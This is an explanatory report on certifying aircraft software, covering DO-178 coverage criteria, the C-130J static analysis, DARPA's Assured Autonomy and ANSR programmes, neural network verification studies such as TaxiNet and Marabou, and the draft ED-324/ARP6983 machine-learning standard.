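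If the programmer accidentally reversed C, the program would treat a stationary right wheel as a turning one. Tests 1 and 2 would still give the right answers and would satisfy level B. Test 3 would reveal the mistake, because the spoilers would go up with both wheels stationary.

But if the programmer had forgotten C and written "A and B", tests 1, 2 and 3 would all pass and give full MC/DC for that code. The spoilers would then stay down whenever only the right wheel was turning. A tester would find this error only by reading the requirement and running test 4. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the existing code, so it can't show what the code should contain.

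### The British analysis of the C-130J

After choosing to buy the C-130J, a Lockheed transport aircraft, the MoD paid for an outside check of the aircraft's software, which was written to DO-178B. The new avionics had to satisfy both civil and military authorities, and the MoD also wanted extensive static analysis. Granville and Harrison (1998) describe this check as a third-party assessment of the aircraft's many safety-critical systems.

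Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Analysts check the order in which instructions can execute and look for variables that are read before they have a value. With suitable tools, they can also work out how the outputs depend on the inputs along each path through the code and compare the result with the specification. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the Lloyd's Register teams, writes in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that Lloyd's Register analysed about half the software and a company called Aerosystems analysed the other half. They covered only levels A and B because analysing everything would have cost too much.

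Andy German of the British defence company QinetiQ published the defect rates in CrossTalk. He doesn't name the aircraft in his table, but Daniels identifies it as the C-130J.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 |
| SPARK | | 4 | |

The numbers are anomalies per thousand lines of code, and the best C and Ada figures are for code that a tool generated automatically. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for the average Ada program, the program would have had one safety-related anomaly in every 4,000 lines. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run. German reported no discernible difference between levels A and B, and concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the faults that static analysis finds. MC/DC is the main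 addition at level A, so the lack of difference suggests that MC/DC in particular did little to reduce anomalies.

Daniels rejects this reading. He says the analysts received most of the software before it had been through the full DO-178B verification process, in order to keep to the schedule. If nobody had yet run the level A tests, the comparison can't show whether those tests work. In an earlier post, *OpenSSL Bug*, he said some of the software was very immature when it arrived. The definition of an anomaly was also broad. In a message reproduced by Lusty (2014) in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, Daniels recalled about seven categories, from defects that affected flight safety to spelling mistakes in the supporting documents.

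Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK* gives a different account, in which Aerosystems did its analysis after the aircraft was certified and found significant safety-critical errors in code already certified to level A. It also claims that SPARK code had a tenth as many errors as Ada code, which had a tenth as many as C code. Praxis sold SPARK tools, and its ratios are larger than those in German's table, where the average Ada program has about six times as many anomalies as the SPARK one. Daniels had worked on the SPARK tools and later joined Praxis, so he had no obvious reason to play down a result that favoured them. The two accounts may partly describe different batches of software, since Daniels allows that some of it might have completed the process.

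The counts are therefore weak evidence of how many faults remain after the DO-178B process is complete, and they don't show that MC/DC is useless. They are better evidence about programming languages, although there was only one SPARK program, and Daniels notes that the best C program did better than the average Ada one.

The military demand for static analysis had practical effects. Daniels analysed the worst program, which had an anomaly for every two lines, and found that its code didn't match its design and its design didn't match its requirements. He understands that Lockheed cancelled that supplier's contract and bought the part elsewhere. Lockheed also adopted SPARK because of the MoD's requirement and, according to Praxis Critical Systems, kept using it on its next, smaller transport aircraft. In one case, a coding error that had survived a week of testing turned up within minutes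 of conversion to SPARK. German put the average cost of such an analysis at less than $13 million per aircraft, under 0.4% of the aircraft's development cost. He thought it would cost even less if developers did the analysis as they wrote the software.

### Evidence about process

The main complaint about DO-178 is that it certifies a way of working, so a manufacturer can meet every objective and still have shown only that its engineers were diligent. Elliott lists related objections from inside the industry, including that DO-178B was not goal-oriented enough and that it required MC/DC so specifically that no alternative was feasible. Reinhardt, in *Considerations in the Preference for and Application of RTCA/DO-178B*, reports that the standard was criticised for not making formal methods mandatory, even while it was the Australian military's preferred choice.

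Part of this criticism is unfair. The tests run on the actual program, and the coverage and traceability records describe that program, so the evidence is not all about process. Safety is also hard to measure directly. Civil regulators generally want a catastrophic failure to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the statistical method Hegna proposed for military software, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Evidence about the development process fills some of that gap.

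NASA replied to the criticism in more detail through a project called Explicate '78, which wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C as an explicit assurance case. This lets critics challenge particular steps of the argument, but it doesn't supply the missing measurement of how much a given objective reduces dangerous errors. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes the kinds of issue that his company, Adelard, still finds in software already certified to a high level of safety, though that work is not specific to aircraft.

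DO-178C addressed some of the objections in 2011. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the core text changed only modestly, but new companion documents covered formal methods, model-based development, object-oriented programming and the approval of software tools. Manufacturers now have a supplement on how to use mathematical proof, but they are not required to use it.

### Why a neural network doesn't fit

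DO-178C works best when people write down what a program should do and then write code that does it. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers set during training.

Changing a neural network's weights can alter its output without affecting test coverage. For example, a single artificial neuron might compute 2x − 3y + 1 and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. With x = 1 and y = 0, the output is 3. With x = 0 and y = 1, the sum is −2, so the output is 0. These two tests run every line and take both branches of the only decision, which satisfies even MC/DC. If the first weight changes from 2 to 200, the same tests still give full coverage, although the first output rises from 3 to 201.

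A network that detects runways repeats this kind of arithmetic millions of times, passing different weights through the same few loops of code. A handful of pictures of one runway on a clear day could exercise all of that code, yet provide almost no evidence about how the network handles fog, snow or a motorway that resembles a runway. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, also objects that full coverage is too easy to reach and can't reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data. Cofer works for Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer that would like to certify such networks.

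Traceability fails for a related reason. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce the error across all the examples, so nobody sets a particular weight to meet a requirement. An engineer can trace the network as a whole to the requirement "find the runway", and can also trace the ordinary code that does the multiplying. But she can't identify the weights that handle wet tarmac, or delete the ones that serve no requirement. An unwanted function in handwritten code usually has its own lines, which a reviewer can find, but in a network it may be spread over thousands of weights that also do useful work.

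Some people in the industry blame unpredictability instead. Hilderman told Military Embedded Systems that a deep neural network gives different answers to the same inputs. A network that keeps learning in flight could do that, but one whose weights are fixed before installation will normally give the same answer each time. Another supplier in the article said that developers can configure the software that runs such a network to satisfy regulators. It is harder to know whether the network's answers are correct.

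The misfit is also less severe for some networks than for others. Cofer points out that at level D engineers mostly test software against its requirements as a black box, and that they can test a network this way too if they also describe its training data and the conditions it is meant for. He thinks small networks with only a few numerical inputs, each with known limits, could eventually qualify for levels as high as A. A computer can check all million combinations of three inputs divided into 100 steps each, but not the roughly 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Cofer saw no way yet for networks that use cameras to meet the higher levels, even under the draft civil standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983.

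## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme produce?

Assured Autonomy produced tools that find and explain the failures of neural networks, and it helped engineers prove a few properties of small networks. It did not make the camera-based networks that Cofer described ready for the higher levels of aviation assurance. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran the programme and tested the tools on military problems. But the programme's best-documented problem, keeping an aircraft near the centreline of a runway, is much the same for an airliner as for a military drone.

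### Aims, money and vehicles

DARPA thought existing standards were inadequate, according to its launch announcement, which the trade outlet I-Connect007 republished. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said they were meant mainly for systems with a human in control and assumed that a system stops learning once it is in use. Another option was to show that an autonomous vehicle has no more accidents than a human driver, but this could take millions of trials over decades. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare, severe accidents.

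DARPA wanted "continual assurance" instead. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), defines this as assurance that engineers establish provisionally at the design stage and then keep checking and updating while the system operates. DARPA expected the programme's tools to become part of design products for both commercial and defence customers. Civilian use was therefore an explicit aim, which is unusual among the practices considered so far, but this does not show that the tools transferred.

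DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for the programme in fiscal year 2018, $17.52 million in 2019 and a request for $25.55 million in 2020. The three-year total would be just under $59 million if Congress granted the full request.

The first phase lasted 18 months and had ended by January 2020, when DARPA described three of its projects in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020).

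| Vehicle | Who evaluated the tools | Who developed them | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test aircraft and a simulator | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow the centreline and avoid obstacles while taxiing |
| Polaris MRZR, a military ground vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Follow a planned path around obstacles |
| Underwater vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seabed without a map |

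Other universities and companies joined these teams or worked alongside them. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. It argued that civil certification rules, which neural networks fit badly, are a barrier for military as well as civilian aircraft, because military buyers also refer to them. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes the software company's plans with four universities for a training method that would make networks provably correct, but it gives no results.

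### A neural network that steers by the centreline

The fullest published results concern TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional hand-coded controller converts these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

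Researchers from two Californian universities and Boeing looked for conditions that would make TaxiNet break this rule (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). They used VerifAI, a toolkit that runs a system in a simulator, measures how badly it performs and uses the results to choose further tests. Engineers describe the possible conditions in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios whose details vary.

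The Scenic program for TaxiNet chose a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six types of cloud, an amount of rain, and a starting position and direction. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres down the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. VerifAI passed each set of choices to the X-Plane flight simulator, where TaxiNet steered for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft often started well off the centreline, the researchers relaxed Boeing's rule for these runs. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there.

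Every run receives a score as well as a pass or a fail. Under Boeing's original rule, the score is 1.5 metres minus the aircraft's greatest distance from the line. An aircraft that strays 1 metre scores 0.5, and one that strays 4 metres scores −2.5. These scores let the search concentrate on conditions that nearly cause a failure, which a pass or fail alone would not reveal.

Failures were easy to find. In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed rule only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. In the first round of testing, Boeing kept the training images secret so that the Berkeley team would not know where to look for failures. The published figures come from a second round, in which the team trained its own copy of the network, but the first round gave similar results.

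The researchers then plotted the scores against each condition to find out why TaxiNet failed. It did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings.

A third problem was harder to explain. TaxiNet did well at noon in clear weather but badly at two or three in the afternoon, when the runway was still bright. It did better in the afternoon when it was cloudy. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows turned off in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

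They also reran the failures with the true position and direction in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the rule every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures, not the controller. This helps an engineer doing hazard analysis. She still has no fixed failure rate for the network, but she can record that its position estimates are wrong on clear afternoons and decide whether to retrain it, move the camera or restrict the hours of operation.

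### Did the failures help to fix the network?

They helped, but less than the headline improvement suggests. The researchers trained several new versions of TaxiNet on the same number of images as before.

| Training images | Runs that met the relaxed rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set covering the full range of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same range, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
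| New set with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on more varied conditions produced 27 of the 31 percentage points gained. Concentrating training on known trouble spots added only a few more, and performance over the rest of the runway got worse. At the intersection, the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres.

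In a further experiment, the researchers gave the network that had succeeded 82% of the time more training, with 20% more images. Its success rate rose to 85% when the extra images covered all conditions, but fell to 73% when they all showed the intersection. Engineers can use a list of failures to find where a network is weak, but adding those cases to its training can make it perform worse elsewhere. Anyone who retrains a network this way has to repeat all the tests, including those it previously passed.

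The 86% also comes from one runway in one simulator. The new training images came from the same program that set the test conditions, or a close variant of it, so the network had an advantage it would not have at an unfamiliar airport. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype nobody intended to deploy.

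DARPA was more enthusiastic, describing the aircraft work as "provably enhancing system safety". That is too strong for the VerifAI results, since a search can find failures but can't prove that none remain. The agency also reported a live exercise in which the test aircraft steered around an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured its camera, because run-time monitors triggered a safe response. It did not say how many times the team ran the exercise or how often it failed.

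VerifAI is also only partly a product of defence funding. Two DARPA programmes funded the taxiing study, along with the National Science Foundation, Toyota and Berkeley Deep Drive, a university centre for automated driving. If a carmaker uses VerifAI today, that is only partly because of a DARPA contract.

### On land and underwater

HRL Laboratories worked on the ground vehicle, which used a learned program to sort laser measurements into "ground" and "not ground" so that it could find obstacles. HRL's tools calculated the circumstances in which an AI system might behave unsafely, and the researchers then confirmed in simulation that it did. DARPA reported that the laser program satisfied mathematical correctness properties and performed significantly better than an earlier system, but it did not publish the properties or the size of the improvement. Driving safely also requires more than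 sorting the measurements correctly.

Vanderbilt's main product was the ALC toolchain, which lets engineers model a system's architecture, collect data, and train, evaluate and verify its learning-enabled components in one place. This could help them keep track of the data and tests behind each version of a network. The team used the toolchain on the underwater vehicle. According to DARPA, the vehicle inspected the seabed structure with only basic instructions, took much less time and energy than before, and did in one mission what would usually take several. These results show that the vehicle became more capable, but not necessarily that it became safer.

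### Proving a property for every input

Neural network verification tries to prove something about every input in a region, even when there are infinitely many, whereas simulation checks a finite number of cases. For a network f, engineers choose a region X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs, then try to prove that f(x) is in S for every x in X. A verifier usually looks for a counterexample, meaning an x in the region whose output is unsafe. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

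A very small network shows why this is difficult. Let

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1.

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose f(x) is a steering command, and any command above 0.2 is unsafe.

The quick method is to work out the range of each part. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second also lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest possible second term from the smallest possible first term gives −1, and doing the reverse gives 1. The method therefore puts f(x) in [−1, 1], which includes unsafe commands, so it can't prove that f(x) is always safe.

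The bounds are true but too wide, because they treat the two terms as independent. To reach 1, the first term would need x = 1 while the second needed x = 0. Splitting the problem at the point where the first ReLU switches on avoids this:

- If x is at most 0.5, the first ReLU is zero. Then f(x) = −x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.
- If x is at least 0.5, the first ReLU equals 2x − 1. Then f(x) = 2x − 1 − x = x − 1, which also lies between −0.5 and 0.

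The true range is [−0.5, 0], so the network never gives an unsafe command. Two lines of algebra prove this, which no number of individual tests could have done.

Each ReLU can be on or off, so each one can double the number of cases a verifier has to check. A network with 128 of them has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Verifiers avoid most of this work by using quick bounds where they are tight enough and splitting ReLUs into separate on and off cases only where they aren't. But the number of cases can still become unmanageable as networks get bigger.

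### The collision-avoidance network

In *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023) checked a network of roughly this size. Cofer had worked on the programme at Collins, and Osipychev was one of the Boeing engineers on the taxiing study. The network turns an aircraft away from an approaching one and then back on course. It has eight inputs (such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft), two layers of 64 neurons, and one output, which sets a turn of up to three degrees per second. Its developers trained it in a simulator that penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to its route.

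The network had already flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft. The verifier, Marabou, nevertheless found serious faults.

Cofer reported that the team did prove one reassuring property, that the network always turns away when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But the team examined six kinds of encounter, including a head-on approach and an aircraft catching up from behind, and the network behaved as expected in only one.

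The most important counterexample concerns the 2,000-metre limit. Proving that an aircraft stays outside it for a whole flight is too hard, because no algorithm can settle that question for every system of this kind. The researchers instead considered the moment when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. At every angle to the other aircraft that they tried, the network could choose a turn that brought the two closer even though a different turn would have kept them apart.

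Marabou also found a point at which changing the network's inputs by only 0.02 switched its output from a strong left turn to a right turn. Most of the inputs are scaled from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so ordinary sensor noise might make the aircraft swing back and forth. The researchers thought the simulator was partly responsible, because training flights seldom reached these dangerous positions and the network had little chance to learn what to do there. They suggested using the counterexamples in later training, although the TaxiNet results are a reason to be careful about doing so.

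This is strong evidence that verification can find faults that a flight test misses, but much weaker evidence that anyone can certify such a network as safe. Marabou handles only linear constraints, so the team had to hold one of the angles constant in each analysis, and for the 2,000-metre limit they also assumed that both aircraft fly at the same speed. These simplifications do little to weaken a counterexample, which needs only one bad case, but a proof of safety would have to cover all the cases that they leave out.

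This kind of verification predates the programme. Marabou's precursor, Reluplex, appeared in 2017, before DARPA's first budget year for Assured Autonomy, and researchers had used it on another family of collision-avoidance networks, ACAS Xu. In the Boeing study, researchers applied an existing method to a network trained in a harder way, without a complete table of correct answers to copy.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

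A study with Airbus gives some idea of the limits. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used Marabou on a network with about 8,000 neurons that labels pictures of objects near a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The network received the pictures at only 32 by 32 pixels, reduced from 224 by 224.

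The network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly. For each of those, the researchers checked whether a limited change in noise, brightness or contrast could produce a wrong label. They reduced the work by almost 60% by using the fact that a network that withstands a large disturbance also withstands every smaller one of the same kind. They allowed more than six hours per check and 80 hours per picture, but the analysis of noise and brightness still ran out of time on 48 pictures.

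The network was more robust to changes in brightness and contrast than to noise, which the researchers found somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is unpredictable. But each proof covers only small changes to one picture. It doesn't cover a picture of the same lorry from another angle, or the 15% of pictures that the network got wrong before any changes were made. Airbus did not intend to put the network in a product in that form.

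The study shows a civilian manufacturer using the same verifier as the Boeing team, on a closely related problem. By the test of transfer used so far, this is partial transfer at best, because the manufacturer used the tool in research and no decision to fly depended on the result.

Verification is becoming routine engineering for small networks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of its commercial software how to check the ACAS Xu networks, using a feature added in the first release of 2026. That feature relies on a different verifier, so it is little evidence of the DARPA programme's influence. Verification is not yet routine for networks that interpret full-sized camera images, and the size of these networks is one reason Cofer has doubts about certifying them.

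### After the first phase

In January 2020 Neema said that "important work needs to be done in subsequent phases" before the technologies could be used in the real world. He wanted the second phase to produce more mature tools that could handle larger systems, cover more hazards and cope better with changing environments, and to improve how vehicles respond when something goes wrong.

Later work made progress on some of this. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021) reports the use of another verifier, Venus, on two Boeing systems to determine when they could operate safely or to produce counterexamples. Boeing and Collins also moved from taxiing to collision avoidance in the air, a harder problem with less time to react. Their demonstration paired a neural network with a conventional backup planner, and they tested it with a moving storm and with a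 deliberately defective network.

Scale remained the main weakness. The Boeing network that Marabou analysed was tiny, and the Airbus study shows how quickly the computation required increases. The published results are demonstrations and analyses, and none shows that a learning-enabled system from the programme entered service. On that evidence, the later phases addressed part of Neema's list but did not make the technologies ready for real use.

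DARPA seems to have reached a similar view. When it announced a follow-on programme in June 2022, DARPA (2022) wrote that high levels of autonomy "still remain elusive" despite better assurance technologies. DARPA was asking for proposals, so it had a reason to stress what was missing, but Cofer's assessment a year later was much the same.

### ANSR

The new programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), changes the AI system itself instead of only checking it. DARPA argued that neural networks learn well from data but are opaque and fragile, while systems built on explicit rules can be assured but work poorly in messy real-world conditions. ANSR combines the two. For example, a drone's network might label a shape as a truck, and a rule might then reject the label because the shape is in the middle of a lake. Engineers can read and check the rule, even if they can't do the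 same for the network.

Some of the people carried over as well. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists Berkeley, Vanderbilt and Collins among the teams developing both the algorithms and the methods for assuring them. The research institute SRI is also on both lists, and its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* puts its funding at $5.4 million.

ANSR's funding rose from $9.62 million in fiscal year 2023 to $14 million in 2024 and $19 million in 2025, then fell to $4 million for 2026, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), which takes its figures from DARPA's budget. The analyst attributes the fall to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing its end.

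DARPA planned ANSR in three phases, starting in computer games and ending with a live exercise at military sites. In the exercise, an autonomous system would carry out a whole surveillance mission, interpreting its surroundings and choosing its own manoeuvres while staying safe. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would test the results. As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published the exercise's outcome, so there is no public figure for ANSR comparable to TaxiNet's 86%.

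## Has the DARPA work entered civil aviation certification?

Parts of the DARPA work have reached the people who write civil aviation guidance, but no public record links any civil requirement to it. Darren Cofer, who worked on Assured Autonomy at Collins Aerospace, belongs to the committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft. NASA tested its own assurance methods on the programme's taxiing problem. But the main ideas in the draft standard are better documented as coming from European regulators and civil companies.

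### Proofs for a bearing monitor

In April 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). It examines whether formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that Marabou attempts, could supply some of the evidence EASA wants before it approves a neural network.

The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. EASA describes its output as an aid to maintenance on the ground. The network doesn't steer the aircraft, but if it overestimates a bearing's remaining life, a worn bearing could stay in service.

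The engineers used statistics to check the quality of the data. They then checked the network for three properties, which Cofer lists as stability, robustness and monotonicity. Suppose x is a set of sensor readings and f(x) is the estimated life in flight hours. The network is stable around x if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ within a distance ε of x.

If the estimate is 200 hours and δ is 10, no disturbance up to size ε may push the estimate below 190 or above 210. Monotonicity means, roughly, that the estimate must not rise as the signs of wear get worse. Robustness, in Cofer's usage, concerns readings near the edge of the conditions engineers designed the network for.

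Four Collins researchers explained the method in a separate paper, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023). They checked each property in the neighbourhood of each point in a test dataset, rather than for all possible readings at once. To do this, they calculated bounds on the network's output and also ran the network in search of a counterexample. This approach makes the work manageable but leaves gaps between the test points, and they left it to later research to calculate how much the approximation could miss.

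EASA also concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs, and the Airbus study of small runway pictures suggests the same. EASA added that the report does not recommend any specific method or tool.

EASA presented the project as part of its own AI plan, and its summary does not mention DARPA. Kirov and colleagues thank two colleagues for bearing data and advice, but no defence funder. They cite Marabou, the analysis of Boeing's collision-avoidance network, and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, which led one of the DARPA teams. Cofer helped to write ForMuLA and presented it in the same talk as the Boeing flight demonstration. This is good evidence that people and knowledge carried over from the DARPA programme, but not that the programme produced ForMuLA.

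EASA planned to use the report in a further research project called MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect and two French partners looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. The project ran for two years with European Union funding, and EASA has since published MLEAP's final report.

Collins also turned the bearing monitor into a public test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes three of the company's networks, of different sizes. DARPA may have contributed to the competition, since *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists an "NN verification competition" among the programme's results. The summary of the charts doesn't name the competition, so the connection is unconfirmed.

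### NASA and the taxiing aircraft

The link to NASA is easier to document. *AI/ML Assurance*, a set of slides by Brat, Ellis and Brandt, lists a "taxiway centerline tracking case study" among the problems NASA used to validate its techniques, and labels it "DARPA use case". The slides also describe NASA as collaborating with the FAA on a draft standard for AI, with a preliminary certification process promised for fiscal year 2024.

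Agogino, Brat and colleagues appear to have published that process in May 2024, in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. They wrote the recommendations to inform the FAA and the committees that draft industry standards, and they cite research on centreline-tracking networks. NASA cannot require manufacturers to follow the recommendations.

Their advice starts with a precise description of a network's operating conditions. The developer must then show that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate for those conditions. The images for a taxiing network meant to operate on clear afternoons would have to include the aircraft's own shadow, which caused trouble for TaxiNet. The developer must also show that the trained network copes with unfamiliar inputs and disturbances, and repeat the checks after converting it into the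 form that runs on the aircraft.

Agogino and colleagues warn that random tests are insufficient for a well-trained component. They suggest adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program changes the conditions in a simulator to provoke failures. VerifAI, a different tool, does something similar, but the resemblance is little evidence of where NASA got the idea. The recommendations don't specify how much evidence is enough for a given severity of failure, which is what a certification engineer would most want to know. The team also had not yet applied all of the recommendations to a single real system.

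Some of the vocabulary has a documented defence source. Agogino and colleagues prefer the term "machine learnt component", but they equate it with "learning-enabled component", for which they cite a 2023 report from the Air Force Research Laboratory. One of them, Ganesh Pai, also co-wrote that report.

Pai has had ties to several of these organisations. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), which proposes a numerical measure of confidence in such systems, gives his email address at SGT, one of the companies on DARPA's aircraft team. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) introduces him as a member of the committee that is writing the new civil standard. The SGT address makes it likely that he knew the DARPA work well, but it doesn't prove that he worked on it or brought any of it to the committee.

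Researchers have also used the taxiing problem, on which DARPA tested its tools, as a worked example for a European civil regulator's requirements. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann extended a NASA analysis tool to help a centreline-tracking network meet EASA's assurance objectives. No decision to let an aircraft fly depended on DARPA's tests or on this study.

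### Scenic on the test track

Scenic, the language that described TaxiNet's test conditions, has also been used to test civilian cars. In 2020, its Berkeley developers worked with the motoring club AAA Northern California and LG Electronics to test an automated car. They used simulation to choose encounters worth testing, then staged some of them with a real car on a closed track. Choosing tests this way can help carmakers with limited track time.

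This is at most a partial transfer, because DARPA was only one of several funders of the Berkeley tools, Scenic's own developers ran the tests, and no regulator required the tests.

A language of this kind could eventually help with aircraft certification. Cofer suggested in 2023 that engineers might use one to generate labelled images and to measure whether a training set is complete. They would count the situations the set covers, such as combinations of weather, lighting and runway, rather than try to cover every arrangement of pixels. He posed this as a research question, and it is still unclear which situations such a count would leave out.

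### The draft civil standard

The draft called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States is the document most likely to determine what civil manufacturers must do. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Like DO-178C, it would carry legal weight only if regulators accepted it as a way to meet their rules.

The basic unit in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the "machine learning constituent", defined as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. In a runway detector, the constituent would include the network and the code that shrinks and adjusts the camera image. Assuring them together makes sense because a fault in that code could ruin the output even if the network worked correctly. Ordinary software around the constituent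 would stay under DO-178C.

Learning assurance is the machine-learning counterpart of the usual development checks. EASA defines it as planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements and generalise, meaning it performs well on inputs it didn't see in training.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes how the draft arranges this work. Aircraft engineers often draw development as a V, going down from requirements to detailed design and up again through tests of larger and larger parts. The draft joins two Vs into a W. In the first, engineers define the model, manage its data, train it and verify the result. In the second, they build the model into the aircraft's hardware and software and check that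 it still performs as well as it did in training. This second check is necessary because engineers usually train the model on powerful computers, but it has to run on limited equipment in the aircraft.

The first edition would cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze before use. It would also go no higher than development assurance level C, at which the worst result of a failure is "major". If the hazard assessment results in level A or B, the manufacturer couldn't use the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for those levels.

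These limits exclude some of DARPA's own examples. Boeing's collision-avoidance network learned from rewards and penalties in a simulator, so the first edition would not cover it at any level. TaxiNet learned from labelled images, which the edition would allow. But it would still need a hazard assessment that rated the consequences of leaving the runway no higher than "major", which might be hard to justify.

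The committee is also running late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. At that stage the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, after a European consultation in August and September 2025 and a second SAE ballot in March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so the standard was still unpublished in early December. The target for supporting reports on worked examples and on learning from rewards is June 2027.

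### Europe and the United States

EASA and the FAA agree that the existing standards leave a gap. To fill it, EASA began with general guidance, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual products and write broader rules later.

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Roadmap in 2020, then guidance for all applicants | Meetings with industry from 2022, then case-by-case agreements |
| Initial limits | No machine learning at levels A or B; labelled examples only | Models fixed before use, starting with less critical functions |
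| Main concern about the draft standard | Whether it will arrive in time for European rule-making | Too much attention to the process, too little to the finished model |

The FAA's objection resembles the old complaint that DO-178 certifies how software is developed. The FAA wants manufacturers to set requirements for measurable features of the trained model and show that the installed system meets them. These features include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. NASA's recommendations and the ForMuLA properties could both help produce this evidence, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not attribute the FAA's list to either.

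The best practical example again comes from Collins. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a small neural network to suggest an efficient altitude to the pilot, in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The company chose a function at level D, where a failure has only minor effects, and gave the FAA details of the network, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the function complies with airworthiness rules. It did not relax its requirements even though the network was a small part of a larger system.

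This matters more for certification than another research demonstration would, because a regulator agreed on the evidence it would accept for a real product. It is also the kind of cautious first step that Cofer recommended in 2023. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say that DARPA paid for the function or that Collins used the programme's tools on it. Approving the method also does not mean that the regulator has approved every aircraft that might carry the function.

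The AI Act puts Europe under more pressure to finish general rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act, and it invited comments on a third version of its guidance until August 2026. By September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) was reporting a move towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. If ED-324 is delayed much further, EASA may have to write more of the detail itself.

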